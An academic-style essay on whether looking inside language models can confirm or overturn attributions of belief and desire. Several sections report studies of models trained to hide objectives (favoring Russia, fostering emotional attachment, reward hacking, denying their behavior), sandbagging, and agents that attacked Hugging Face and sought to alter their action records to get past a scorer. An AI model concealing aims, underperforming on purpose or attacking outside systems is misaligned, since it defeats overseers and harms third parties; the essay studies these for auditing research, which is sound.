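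The researchers first asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then to name it. The direction for "soccer" was strong just before the model answered "Soccer", and swapping it for "rugby" made the model name rugby. They then split the model's full activation patterns for various concepts into a part in reportable form and a remainder. The reportable part made up only 6 to 7 percent of a pattern's variance, but swapping it alone brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers 59 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for swapping the remainder. Most of what the model represents about a concept therefore contributes very little to what it can report about it.

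A model can also use information without having it in reportable form. The researchers had Claude continue passages with lines of a fixed width. It broke its lines in about the right place, which requires keeping track of their length, but no number appeared in reportable form. When they asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and Claude correctly answered 46. Swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties changed this answer to 65, but the same swap had no effect on where Claude broke the line when it was continuing the text.

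As with the invented direction *T*, the change affected what the model said but not what it did. The researchers found the same with passages in Spanish. After they replaced "Spanish" with "French", Claude said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

A strict internal realist should conclude that the answer and the line break do not come from one belief. A functionalist has a better case for a single belief here than with *T*. Across eleven passages, Claude nearly always both answered correctly and broke the line in the right place, so without intervention both states track the line's actual length. They may be two parts of one belief, one used for answering and the other for breaking the line.

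The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it could easily miss a reportable description of a procedure. It can still find a procedure's intermediate results. While Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21 and then 42 appeared in reportable form before the answer, 49. If asked for these intermediate results, the model might well give them correctly. Its account of how it added 4 and 17 would deserve less trust, because Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly said that it carried the 1 when adding.

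## Goals and motives: evidence from models trained to have a known aim

Researchers found out how Claude adds despite its false account of the process, because they knew the right sum and could trace the steps that led to it. A model could also be mistaken or lying about what it wants, and then researchers have nothing comparable to check its account against.

### No answer key for desire

Researchers can use facts about the world to label the training data for a truth probe. They can mark "Paris is in France" as true because its truth doesn't depend on what the model thinks. But facts about France don't settle whether the model wants the user to see the Eiffel Tower. To train a probe for desire, researchers would have to sort outcomes into those the model wants and those it doesn't, which is what they hoped to learn from the probe.

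Researchers could label a model's goals by what it says it wants, but a model that conceals its goals would give them false labels, and the probe would learn to predict what the model says. Labels based on its choices are not much better, because choices also depend on beliefs. Suppose the travel-booking model keeps recommending one hotel chain. It may want the chain to make money, or it may want its users to sleep well and believe that the chain has the best beds. A probe trained on its recommendations would pick out the chain's hotels in either case. Chalmers notes that researchers who look for attitudes inside AI systems have mostly studied belief and knowledge, and the lack of labels for goals is probably one reason.

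Hidden knowledge is easier to check than a hidden goal. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained one model to keep a keyword ("gold") secret and another to conceal that it knew the user's gender. An investigator who extracts "gold" has found what the first model was hiding, but learning that a model is processing something about AI regulation does not yet show whether it wants more regulation or less.

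### What it takes to want something

In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede compare two lists of conditions for desire. The shorter list comes from work on language agents by Goldstein and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini. Under it, a desire must have content that the world can satisfy or fail to satisfy, it must have effects, and the generalizations people ordinarily make about desires must be largely true of it. The main one is that someone who desires an outcome is disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if her beliefs were true.

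Cappelen and Dever take the longer list from the philosopher Timothy Schroeder. On this view, a system desires something if it meets enough of these conditions, none of which is strictly required:

- It tends to do whatever it believes is likely to bring the thing about.
- It tends to be pleased when the thing seems to be so and displeased when it doesn't.
- It tends to believe that the thing is good.
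- It tends to attend to reasons for having the thing.
- Information that bears on the thing tends to capture its attention.
- It tends to desire what is good.
- It tends to desire what it needs to survive and reproduce.
- It normally desires pleasure and is averse to pain.

A travel-booking model that wanted to fill the chain's hotels might meet the first, fourth and fifth conditions without feeling pleasure or needing to reproduce. It is unclear from the list whether meeting three conditions is enough. Looking inside the model may not test the conditions about attention, because activity in a transformer's attention mechanism need not mean that the model is attending to anything in Schroeder's sense.

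Friedman and Duede suspect that even perfect access to a model's internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient for finding out what it desires. Both lists support the claim that such access may not be sufficient. On either list, a system that desires something must have at least some of the dispositions described, and a record of activations from a single prompt cannot show those. Someone with all the weights could work out the dispositions by running the model in many situations, but she would then be studying its behavior. Whether access is necessary depends more on the choice of list. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's conditions require a state with content and effects, so on their account behavior could at best be good evidence of such a state.

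### Planting an aim and hiding it

Researchers can create a case where the right answer is known by training a model to have an aim and conceal it, then asking people who don't know the aim to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high marks from the scoring system used in training without doing what the developers intended. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective. In a similar 2025 study, Taylor and colleagues asked investigators to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. The models' behavior alone was not enough to identify them.

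Four teams working on one model cannot show much about which methods are best, and a team that has learned the answer cannot play the game again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI system as the investigator and gave it 56 models to audit. The models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and each had one of 14 hidden behaviors. For example, one model favored Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another tried to make users emotionally attached to it.

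The researchers implanted each behavior in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which a model called PRISM-4 had behaved that way, and the researchers then told these models that they were PRISM-4. They also trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive replies or by using a tougher method that also penalized confessions. They made one model for each combination of the 14 behaviors, two implanting methods and two concealment methods, for a total of 56.

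The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the implanted behavior, and another language model judged whether any of them matched. The investigator audited each model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | Looks inside the model? | Audits that succeeded |
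| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply already begun, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| Pushing activations toward honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Each of the three best tools made the audited model write in an unusual situation. One had it continue a passage outside the chat format, another had it write the user's next message, and the third had it finish a reply whose first words the investigator had chosen. A helper model wrote many varied prompts for these techniques and returned all the results. Without the helper, the three techniques were no better than chatting with the audited model.

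The five tools that used activations included sparse autoencoders and "activation oracles", which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, these tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On the corresponding models trained on conversations, the rate stayed at about 34 percent. On models with the tougher training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 points for those trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on conversations. These gains and losses nearly cancel, so over all 56 models the investigator did about as well with the tools as by chatting alone.

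This is a fair test of what a small AI investigator can do with such tools, but it may understate how much information the activations contain. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests checked for. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have followed up this good clue.

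The benchmark also doesn't measure how often an investigator would find an aim in a model that has none, because every model had something to find. The investigator had to make ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if one was right, even if the other nine were wrong. Only the answer key could identify the right one. Pushing activations toward honesty often made models admit to misaligned behavior they did not have, and without the key, a developer might easily have believed them.

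### Whether an audit discovers a desire

One of the models criticized proposals to regulate AI when users asked about specific legislation. The investigator identified this behavior in 1 of 16 audits of a version trained on documents when it could only chat with the model, and in 8 when it also had a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and to criticism of governments, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the model showed its bias.

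An internal realist may say that the investigator glimpsed a desire and then confirmed it. An interpretationist can say that the investigator found a disposition sooner because it knew what to ask about. The interpretationist's reading fits this case better, because the features showed the subject but not what the model wanted, which the investigator learned from the model's answers. Two of the tools that used only behavior led to success in 15 of 16 audits.

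The answer key doesn't support realism either, because it records behavior. To check that the training had worked, Sheshadri and colleagues tested each model in 50 situations designed to bring out its behavior and had another model score the replies. Some of the 14 behaviors are barely aims. One model becomes much peppier as a conversation goes on, with no obvious outcome it is trying to achieve. Making the user emotionally attached is more plausibly an aim, since a model could pursue it in many different ways.

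A further problem is that training on documents may have given the model a belief where the researchers meant to give it a desire. The model read thousands of reports that PRISM-4 acts in a certain way, and then learned that it was PRISM-4. Similarly, a person can learn from her friends that she interrupts people, even though she has no desire to interrupt. An investigator who got such a model to continue raw text might only be recovering what it had learned from the reports. That would explain why this tool did so well on models trained on documents, succeeding in 86.6 percent of audits when they had the milder concealment training, and why these models confessed more readily than those trained on conversations.

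Concealment is much weaker evidence of an aim in these models than it normally is in people, who hide what they want when they expect others to stop them. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the concealment separately, then added the resulting weight changes to those that produced the behavior. A model might therefore deny its behavior even when admitting to it would further its supposed aim.

A test of desire has to change what the model believes about how to get what it wants. Imagine that developers train the travel-booking model to fill one chain's hotels, and that auditors find a state that is active whenever it recommends one. The developers then let it write hotel reviews, which it never did in training, and tell it that users have begun to avoid any hotel it recommends. Three results would be informative:

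- The model stops recommending the chain and praises it in reviews instead. Suppressing the state ends the reviews, and when the warning is absent it also ends the recommendations, while the model's knowledge of hotels stays the same. This would favor the realist, especially if auditors who knew about the state had predicted the reviews and those who had seen only the recommendations had not.
- The model switches to reviews, but after a thorough search the auditors find only separate states for reviews and recommendations, with nothing that coordinates them. This would favor the interpretationist, because attributing a single desire would still predict what the model does while no common inner state corresponded to it.
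- The model goes on recommending the chain although it has learned that this drives guests away. Both should then doubt that it wants to fill the hotels, and say that training gave it a habit.

The audits in *AuditBench* were not designed to distinguish these results, but they show that an investigator can sometimes discover what training did to a model. That is useful to a developer whether or not the model wants anything. This may be harder to do with a real model. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training on a narrow behavior changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. An aim that emerged gradually from ordinary training could leave fainter traces.

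### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had deliberately trained them to do this, so there was no known aim to check explanations of their behavior against. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI reported that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the benchmark. But in August, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the program that scored their work operated.

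The investigators used about 1,300 records of agents' actions, along with the messages agents had sent one another. The records included each agent's chain of thought, the text it wrote for itself while working. AI systems examined the records of 100 agents that had joined the attack in its busiest hour and tagged every motive they found. They tagged 97 agents as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. When they had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose understanding the scorer for about 60 percent and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 percent.

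These counts support METR's conclusion only moderately, since most agents showed both interests. The agents' existing knowledge is better evidence. They had worked out how to produce the required answers, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer reached in a forbidden way. Stealing the same answers would not have helped them, but learning how the scorer worked might have.

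The agents' belief was false, because OpenAI's scorer made no such check. They could have passed by submitting the answers they had. An interpreter who followed Dennett and began by assuming that they believed every relevant truth would have predicted that they would submit and stop. To explain what they did, she has to attribute a false belief to them, and she can trace that belief to a paper they had read on the benchmark, which led them to expect the check. This is a strong case for describing the agents in terms of beliefs and desires, since their behavior looks pointless if we consider only the facts about the scorer.

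An internal realist will want to know whether the reasons given in the chain of thought caused the agents' actions. Claude's invented calculation of a cosine shows that such text can be wrong about what produced an answer. There is some reason to trust the chain of thought here. The agents looked for ways to alter the records of their actions but showed no apparent interest in altering their reasoning, so they were probably not writing it to impress the scorer. They could still have been wrong about their own motives, or had only vague ones. One of the agents that coordinated the attack wrote that it might find logs of earlier attempts at its task and that even failed attempts could contain new ideas, which is consistent with either motive.

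METR acknowledges weaknesses in the analysis. The investigators did not have time to check the tags carefully, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack were also running on that model. The investigators could not question the model behind most of the other agents because OpenAI had deactivated it, so they could not try telling it that the scorer ignores how agents reach their answers. If the agents only wanted to get past the scorer, learning this should have ended their interest in Hugging Face.

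The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes experiments that change a model's situation to find out why it acts as it does. Models took more unauthorized actions when they had stronger incentives, as one would expect if they had aims. But changes without strategic significance, such as clarifying or modifying the instructions, had a comparable influence. A clarification can tell a model what its developers want, so responding to it is compatible with having stable aims. But if mere changes of wording matter as much as incentives, an attributed motive may predict what models do on average and still often fail to predict what a model does in a particular case.

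People can disagree about a model's motive even when they have experiments. In a discussion of *Why did my model do that?*, participants dispute whether harmless explanations such as confusion fully account for the underperformance of OpenAI's model o3 on math questions, or whether o3 was holding back deliberately. A confused model should improve when someone explains the questions more clearly, while a model that is holding back should improve when it no longer has anything to gain from a low score, even if the questions stay the same.

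## Whether a finding inside a model can confirm or overturn an attribution

Suppose researchers looked inside o3 and found a state that was active whenever it got an easy math question wrong. They could call the state confusion or an intention to fail. To choose, they would have to find out what triggers the state and what it leads to, which means studying the questions o3 receives and the answers it gives. One might conclude from this that a finding inside a model can improve predictions but can never show that an attribution was right or wrong.

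### Reading the inside is interpretation too

Researchers call a direction in the activations a truth direction because it separates true statements from false ones and pushing the activations along it changes whether the model answers "TRUE". They would call a state a goal if it were active when the model pursued something and if suppressing it ended the pursuit. Both labels depend on the model's inputs and outputs, as does an attribution based on a conversation. So a probe gives a researcher more data to interpret and helps her make better predictions, but it doesn't give her an independent standard for checking an interpretation.

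Cappelen and Dever give an example from image recognition. Researchers find the image that activates a unit most strongly, see a dog's snout in it and conclude that the network recognizes dogs partly by detecting snouts. But the image is only an arrangement of pixels, and it was the researchers who called it a snout. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a person whose active neurons form the shape of Argentina whenever she thinks about Aristotle. The shape wouldn't show that she was thinking about Argentina.

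A realist can accept all of this and still reject the conclusion. People first calibrated thermometers against things they could already recognize, such as melting ice and boiling water. They could then discover that a cellar that felt warm in winter and cool in summer had hardly changed temperature. They relied on their sense of hot and cold to set up the thermometer, but could still use it to correct that sense in particular cases.

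The same can happen with a label for an inner state. Suppose researchers use thousands of questions about museums, stations and bridges to identify a state in the travel-booking model that matches the locations the model gives. Changing the state changes both answers and bookings. Then the model tells a user that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome while the state stands for Paris. The researchers did not use this conversation to choose the label, so the label can conflict with the model's answer. They have good reason to doubt that the model believed what it told the user.

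An interpretationist may reply that the researchers could just as well drop the label. They should if the state conflicted with the model's answers in most conversations, just as people would throw away a thermometer whose readings conflicted with every other sign of temperature. But if the label has worked on many questions that weren't used to choose it, it deserves some trust in a single conflict. A finding inside the model can therefore overturn a particular attribution, but not all of them at once, because the researchers needed most of them to be right to label the state.

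The interpretationist and the realist would both stop saying that the model believes the tower is in Rome. The interpretationist would do so because of what the state suggests about the model's other behavior, while the realist would do so because of the state itself.

### Behavior first

In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede argue that researchers looking for beliefs should first observe what a model does in many settings, rather than begin, as they often do, with a candidate inner state and check it against a list of conditions such as Herrmann and Levinstein's. Researchers can vary the model's training, standing instructions, prompts, tools, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. Friedman and Duede want the tests to be severe, meaning that a model without the trait in question would almost certainly fail.

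Friedman and Duede draw on neuroscience, where Krakauer and colleagues criticized a similar reliance on circuits in 2017. Someone who studied only an ostrich feather would never guess that flight exists. She would need to see birds flap their wings before she could ask what feathers contribute to flight.

A second example concerns weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by producing an electric field and sensing distortions in it. When two of these fish meet, each adjusts its field to avoid jamming the other's. Scientists mapped this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They learned only later, by watching fish catch prey, that such broad signals mostly serve communication, while prey produce narrow ones. They then applied narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

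Friedman and Duede also describe research that doesn't examine a model's internals. Geng and colleagues asked language models about moral and political issues, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated an issue or read about it, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. A developer worried about the effects of long conversations can use this result without deciding whether models have opinions.

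The case for starting with behavior is convincing, but behavior need not settle the question. Scientists used the fish's hunting to choose which signals to try, then learned something about the mechanism that the hunting had not shown them. Claude's account of carrying the 1 likewise raised a question that researchers answered by tracing the circuit. Geng and colleagues' result needs a similar follow-up. A model that changes both its opinion and its choice after a debate may have been persuaded, or it may be going along with the conversation. Examining an internal state that tracked the model's opinions in other settings could help researchers tell which.

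Evidence from inside a model can also come from severe tests. Early truth probes failed one such test, in which researchers added the word "not". Friedman and Duede could accept much of this reply, since they think interpretability research is worth pursuing and deny only that it provides the largest part of the explanation.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Cappelen and Dever go further and argue that detecting an inner representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a mental state. They use the example of the dog's snout to argue against sufficiency. They allow that something, such as a reliable causal link to snouts, could make the image an image of a snout. They also allow that probe results combined with philosophical argument could support conclusions about thought.

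This concession makes their point less damaging than it seems. If inner evidence is insufficient without a theory of content, so is behavioral evidence, including conversations. The word "Paris" on a screen is also an arrangement of pixels. Cappelen and Dever treat it as an answer because of what surrounds it, and a researcher can appeal to what surrounds an inner state, including its effects. The picture of a snout shows only what activates the unit. An intervention would also show what the unit does, which would leave less room for an arbitrary label.

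To argue that following a rule doesn't require an internal process that applies it at the time, Cappelen and Dever imagine a speaker whose brain contains a module that applies the rules of grammar. She rarely uses it when she talks. Instead, she recalls a sentence she has heard and swaps a few words. At other times, the module checks sentences made this way and corrects her shortcuts when they break the rules. They think she is following the rules whenever she speaks, although a recording of her brain at that moment would show only the shortcuts. The module need not even be in her head, since a linguist or a community could correct her instead. Similarly, a language model might reason by a logical rule that researchers could not find at work in its activations.

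This is a good reason not to conclude much from a failed search of the activations behind one answer, but it doesn't make the model's internals irrelevant. A community can supply the standard that makes a sentence correct, but a belief is also supposed to explain why its owner does one thing and not another. Suppose two models receive the same messages and use the same random numbers, but one books Paris and the other books Rome. Whatever standards their communities set, some difference inside the models must be responsible, even if researchers fail to find it or find that it is too scattered to count as a single state.

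### Several mechanisms that pass the same tests

Realists have a more technical problem if researchers can't tell which mechanism they have found. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to test an enormous number of explanations. They ask whether explanations are "identifiable", a term borrowed from statistics, meaning that only one explanation passes the tests.

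One network had two hidden layers of three units each and learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. A network could do this by checking whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then outputting 1 if only the first check succeeds. It could also check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either check succeeds. Someone describing what the network represents between input and output would give different answers in the two cases.

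Méloux and colleagues first searched for parts of the network that produced all the right outputs by themselves, and found 85 such circuits. They then counted the ways of assigning a logical step to each unit, and found about 536 per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 explanations in total. They also started from two algorithms and looked for places in the network where each could be located, so that swapping internal values always had the effect expected from the algorithm. They found such placements for both algorithms, 159 in total.

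The problem got worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the problem, but the improvement stopped at about four tasks. Language models perform far more than four tasks, so explanations of them may be more constrained. But Méloux and colleagues reasonably say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show that it does.

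The result of the swapping test depends heavily on how researchers translate activations into the steps of an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm passes the test on any network that performs the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input.

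In their experiments, a network could pass the swapping test without being able to perform the task. The task was to read that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, then name Juana as the recipient. Language models with random weights can't do this, yet with a flexible translation they passed the test 100 percent of the time. The translation itself had learned the task, much as a long enough program could find beliefs in any network by supplying them itself.

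There is some reason to prefer linear translations to flexible ones. The flexible translations failed when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that had not appeared in training. Linear translations came close to perfect only on the fully trained model, and their success followed the model's own ability more closely than that of the flexible translations did. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds some support, reporting that as of August 2025 nobody had found a pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable nonlinearly. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify the preference, and linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

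Linear translations can also mislead, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show with an example from grammar. English speakers choose between "is" and "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural, not by whether it is a man or a woman. Suppose that one activation in a model is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, but nothing later in the model uses it. Another is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and the model uses it to choose the verb. Researchers who suspect that gender decides the verb might treat the sum of the two numbers as their variable:

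| | Gender activation | Number activation | Sum | Verb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The man" | −2 | −1 | −3 | is |
| "The woman" | 2 | −1 | 1 | is |
| "The man", with the sum from "the woman" | 0 | 1 | 1 | are |

In the last row, the researchers replaced the sum of the two activations and kept their difference the same. The verb changes, so gender seems to determine it, although the model never uses gender to choose the verb. Changing the gender activation alone would reveal the mistake, because the verb would stay the same. The researchers found misleading features of this kind in two real tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

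Better controls can rule out some errors in interpreting real language models. In an experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), switching off twelve selected units reduced a small model's margin in favor of the right capital by 27 percent, while switching off random units did almost nothing. But there was no evidence that the twelve units stored facts about capitals or carried anything else specific to the question, because giving them the values they had on questions about other capitals also made almost no difference.

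Two-step questions gave better evidence. In one, the model had to get from the Eiffel Tower to France, and then from France to Paris. When Yavuz replaced the values of twelve units with those from a question whose answer was France, the model answered "France". Across three models, similar replacements made the answer begin with the middle step in 26 of 32 cases, while replacing the values of random units never did. The replacements reversed the model's preference in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, either of two groups of units with no members in common was enough to reverse it.

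This redundancy is not a problem for a functionalist, because two groups of units can each be enough to support the same belief. It is more of a problem for a strict realist who wants to identify the belief with one particular state, and for anyone whose results depend on how they ran the analysis. *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that replacing some examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and offers guarantees of stability as a remedy. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible choices of analysis and reports that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable, so they are not merely different descriptions of one mechanism.

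Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic response. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions, and someone who only wants to predict and control a system can use either. A realist about belief can take this attitude to most details of the wiring. She doesn't need to know which of 85 circuits is the real one if all of them include a state for the tower's location that guides the booking. She has to suspend judgment only when the remaining explanations disagree about whether there is such a state or what it represents.

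That disagreement can suggest the next experiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that explanations that fit the same data equally well can diverge without limit on new data. Researchers can therefore look for a new question or tool on which the rival explanations differ.

### An update from even odds

How far a finding should move someone depends on how likely it would have been if the attribution were false. Suppose she thinks it as likely as not that the travel-booking model believes the tower is in Paris. Researchers then train a probe that successfully reads the tower's location from the activations. She thinks the chance of this was 0.95 if the model has the belief and 0.60 if it doesn't, since a model can easily contain information that it never uses. Her new probability is

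0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 0.61

Next the researchers change the state, and both the answer and the booking change to match. She gives this result a chance of 0.8 if the model has the belief and 0.1 if it doesn't:

0.61 × 0.8 / (0.61 × 0.8 + 0.39 × 0.1) ≈ 0.93

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an intervention is stronger evidence than a probe. The intervention can also count against the attribution. If changing the state had made no difference, her probability would have fallen to about 0.26, well below its starting value.

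Her conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 0.1. If the researchers had tried many translations until one passed, the chance of success without the belief might be 0.5, and her final probability should be about 0.72. *Parasite Features* and the experiments on random networks are good reasons to ask how long the researchers searched, and whether they tested the result on examples they had not used in the search.

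People with different theories of belief can also go through this calculation with different hypotheses in mind:

- A functional-role realist wants to know whether some state or set of states does the work of the belief. The intervention tests this almost directly, so 0.8 and 0.1 are reasonable figures for her.
- A discrete-state realist wants to know whether there is a separate state for this belief. States that were not separate could easily produce the same result, so she might put the chance of success without such a state at 0.4. That leaves her at about 0.76 until she learns whether the change left beliefs about other landmarks alone.
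- Someone who accepts the real-patterns view wants to know whether attributing the belief shortens the description of what the model does. A state that guides both answers and bookings is a reason to expect the saving to continue as more data come in.
- Lewis's interpreter wants the assignment of beliefs that best satisfies his principles, given all the physical facts. The state is one of those facts, but it matters mainly for what it reveals about the model's evidence and dispositions.
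- A behavior-only interpretationist wants to know whether the best account of what the model does and would do includes the belief. For her, the experiments are evidence about requests that nobody has made yet. If she already knew how the model would respond to every request, no experiment on its insides could change her mind.

### What each view should conclude

Suppose the model's known behavior fits the belief that the tower is in Paris, and researchers then look inside. They may find a matching state that the model uses, or one they can read but changing it has no effect. They may find no such state. Or they may trace the behavior to something that doesn't look like a belief, such as a large collection of narrow rules. The table gives the verdict on the attribution that should follow from each view.

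| View | State found and used | Found but unused | Not found | Unexpected mechanism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavior-only interpretationism | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stands, unless it leads researchers to behavior that doesn't fit |
| Lewis's version | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stands, unless it changes what we should say about the model's evidence or dispositions |
| Real patterns | Stands | Stands | Stands | Falls if a simpler account of the mechanism predicts at least as well |
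| Functional-role realism | Stands | Undecided | Falls if the search was thorough | Stands if it includes states that together play the role |
| Discrete-state realism | Stands if the state is separate | Undecided | Falls if the search was thorough | Falls unless it includes a separate state |

On the first three views, a failed search does not overturn the attribution, because the behavior that supported it is still there, as it was with the trading aliens. Critics may complain that these views ignore the search, but it should make an interpretationist less confident about new situations. If nothing connects the model's answers to its bookings, the two may stop matching as soon as someone gives it a new tool. The new behavior would then overturn the attribution, and the failed search would have been a reason to expect it.

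Lewis's interpreter knows about Karl's inner states, but none of Lewis's principles requires a particular state for each belief, so the leniency of his row is justified. Someone who adds that requirement has moved to functional-role realism, and the row for that view applies instead.

On the real patterns view, whether an unexpected mechanism overturns an attribution of belief depends on how simple the mechanism is. ELIZA's script is simple enough to make attributing beliefs to ELIZA redundant, but the Othello network's narrow rules are not. Millhouse's version of the view is stricter than Dennett's, because on his version an unused or missing state would make the model a poorer example of a believer.

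A realist need not reject the attribution when the state turns out to be unused. Something in the model still produces the right bookings, and the researchers may have altered an unused copy of the information. They have learned that this state is not the belief, but they would have to rule out the other candidates to learn that the model has no such belief.

The weight a realist should give a failed search for a mental state depends on how reliable the method is. Suppose a method never finds a state that isn't there but finds one that is there 60 percent of the time. Starting from even odds, a failed search lowers the probability of the state to 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. If the method succeeded 95 percent of the time, the probability would fall to about 0.05. Nobody knows the real rate for beliefs in language models, but Lindsey and colleagues' circuit tracing was informative for only a minority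 of prompts, so for now a realist who finds nothing should usually suspend judgment.

The last cell in the bottom row is more lenient than it may look, because a discrete-state realist cares about whether there is a separate state, not about how the model computes it. The Othello network stores its discs separately enough that discovering its narrow rules gives her no reason to withdraw an attribution about a disc. If the rules produced moves directly, without a stored board, she should withdraw the attribution even if the network played the same moves.
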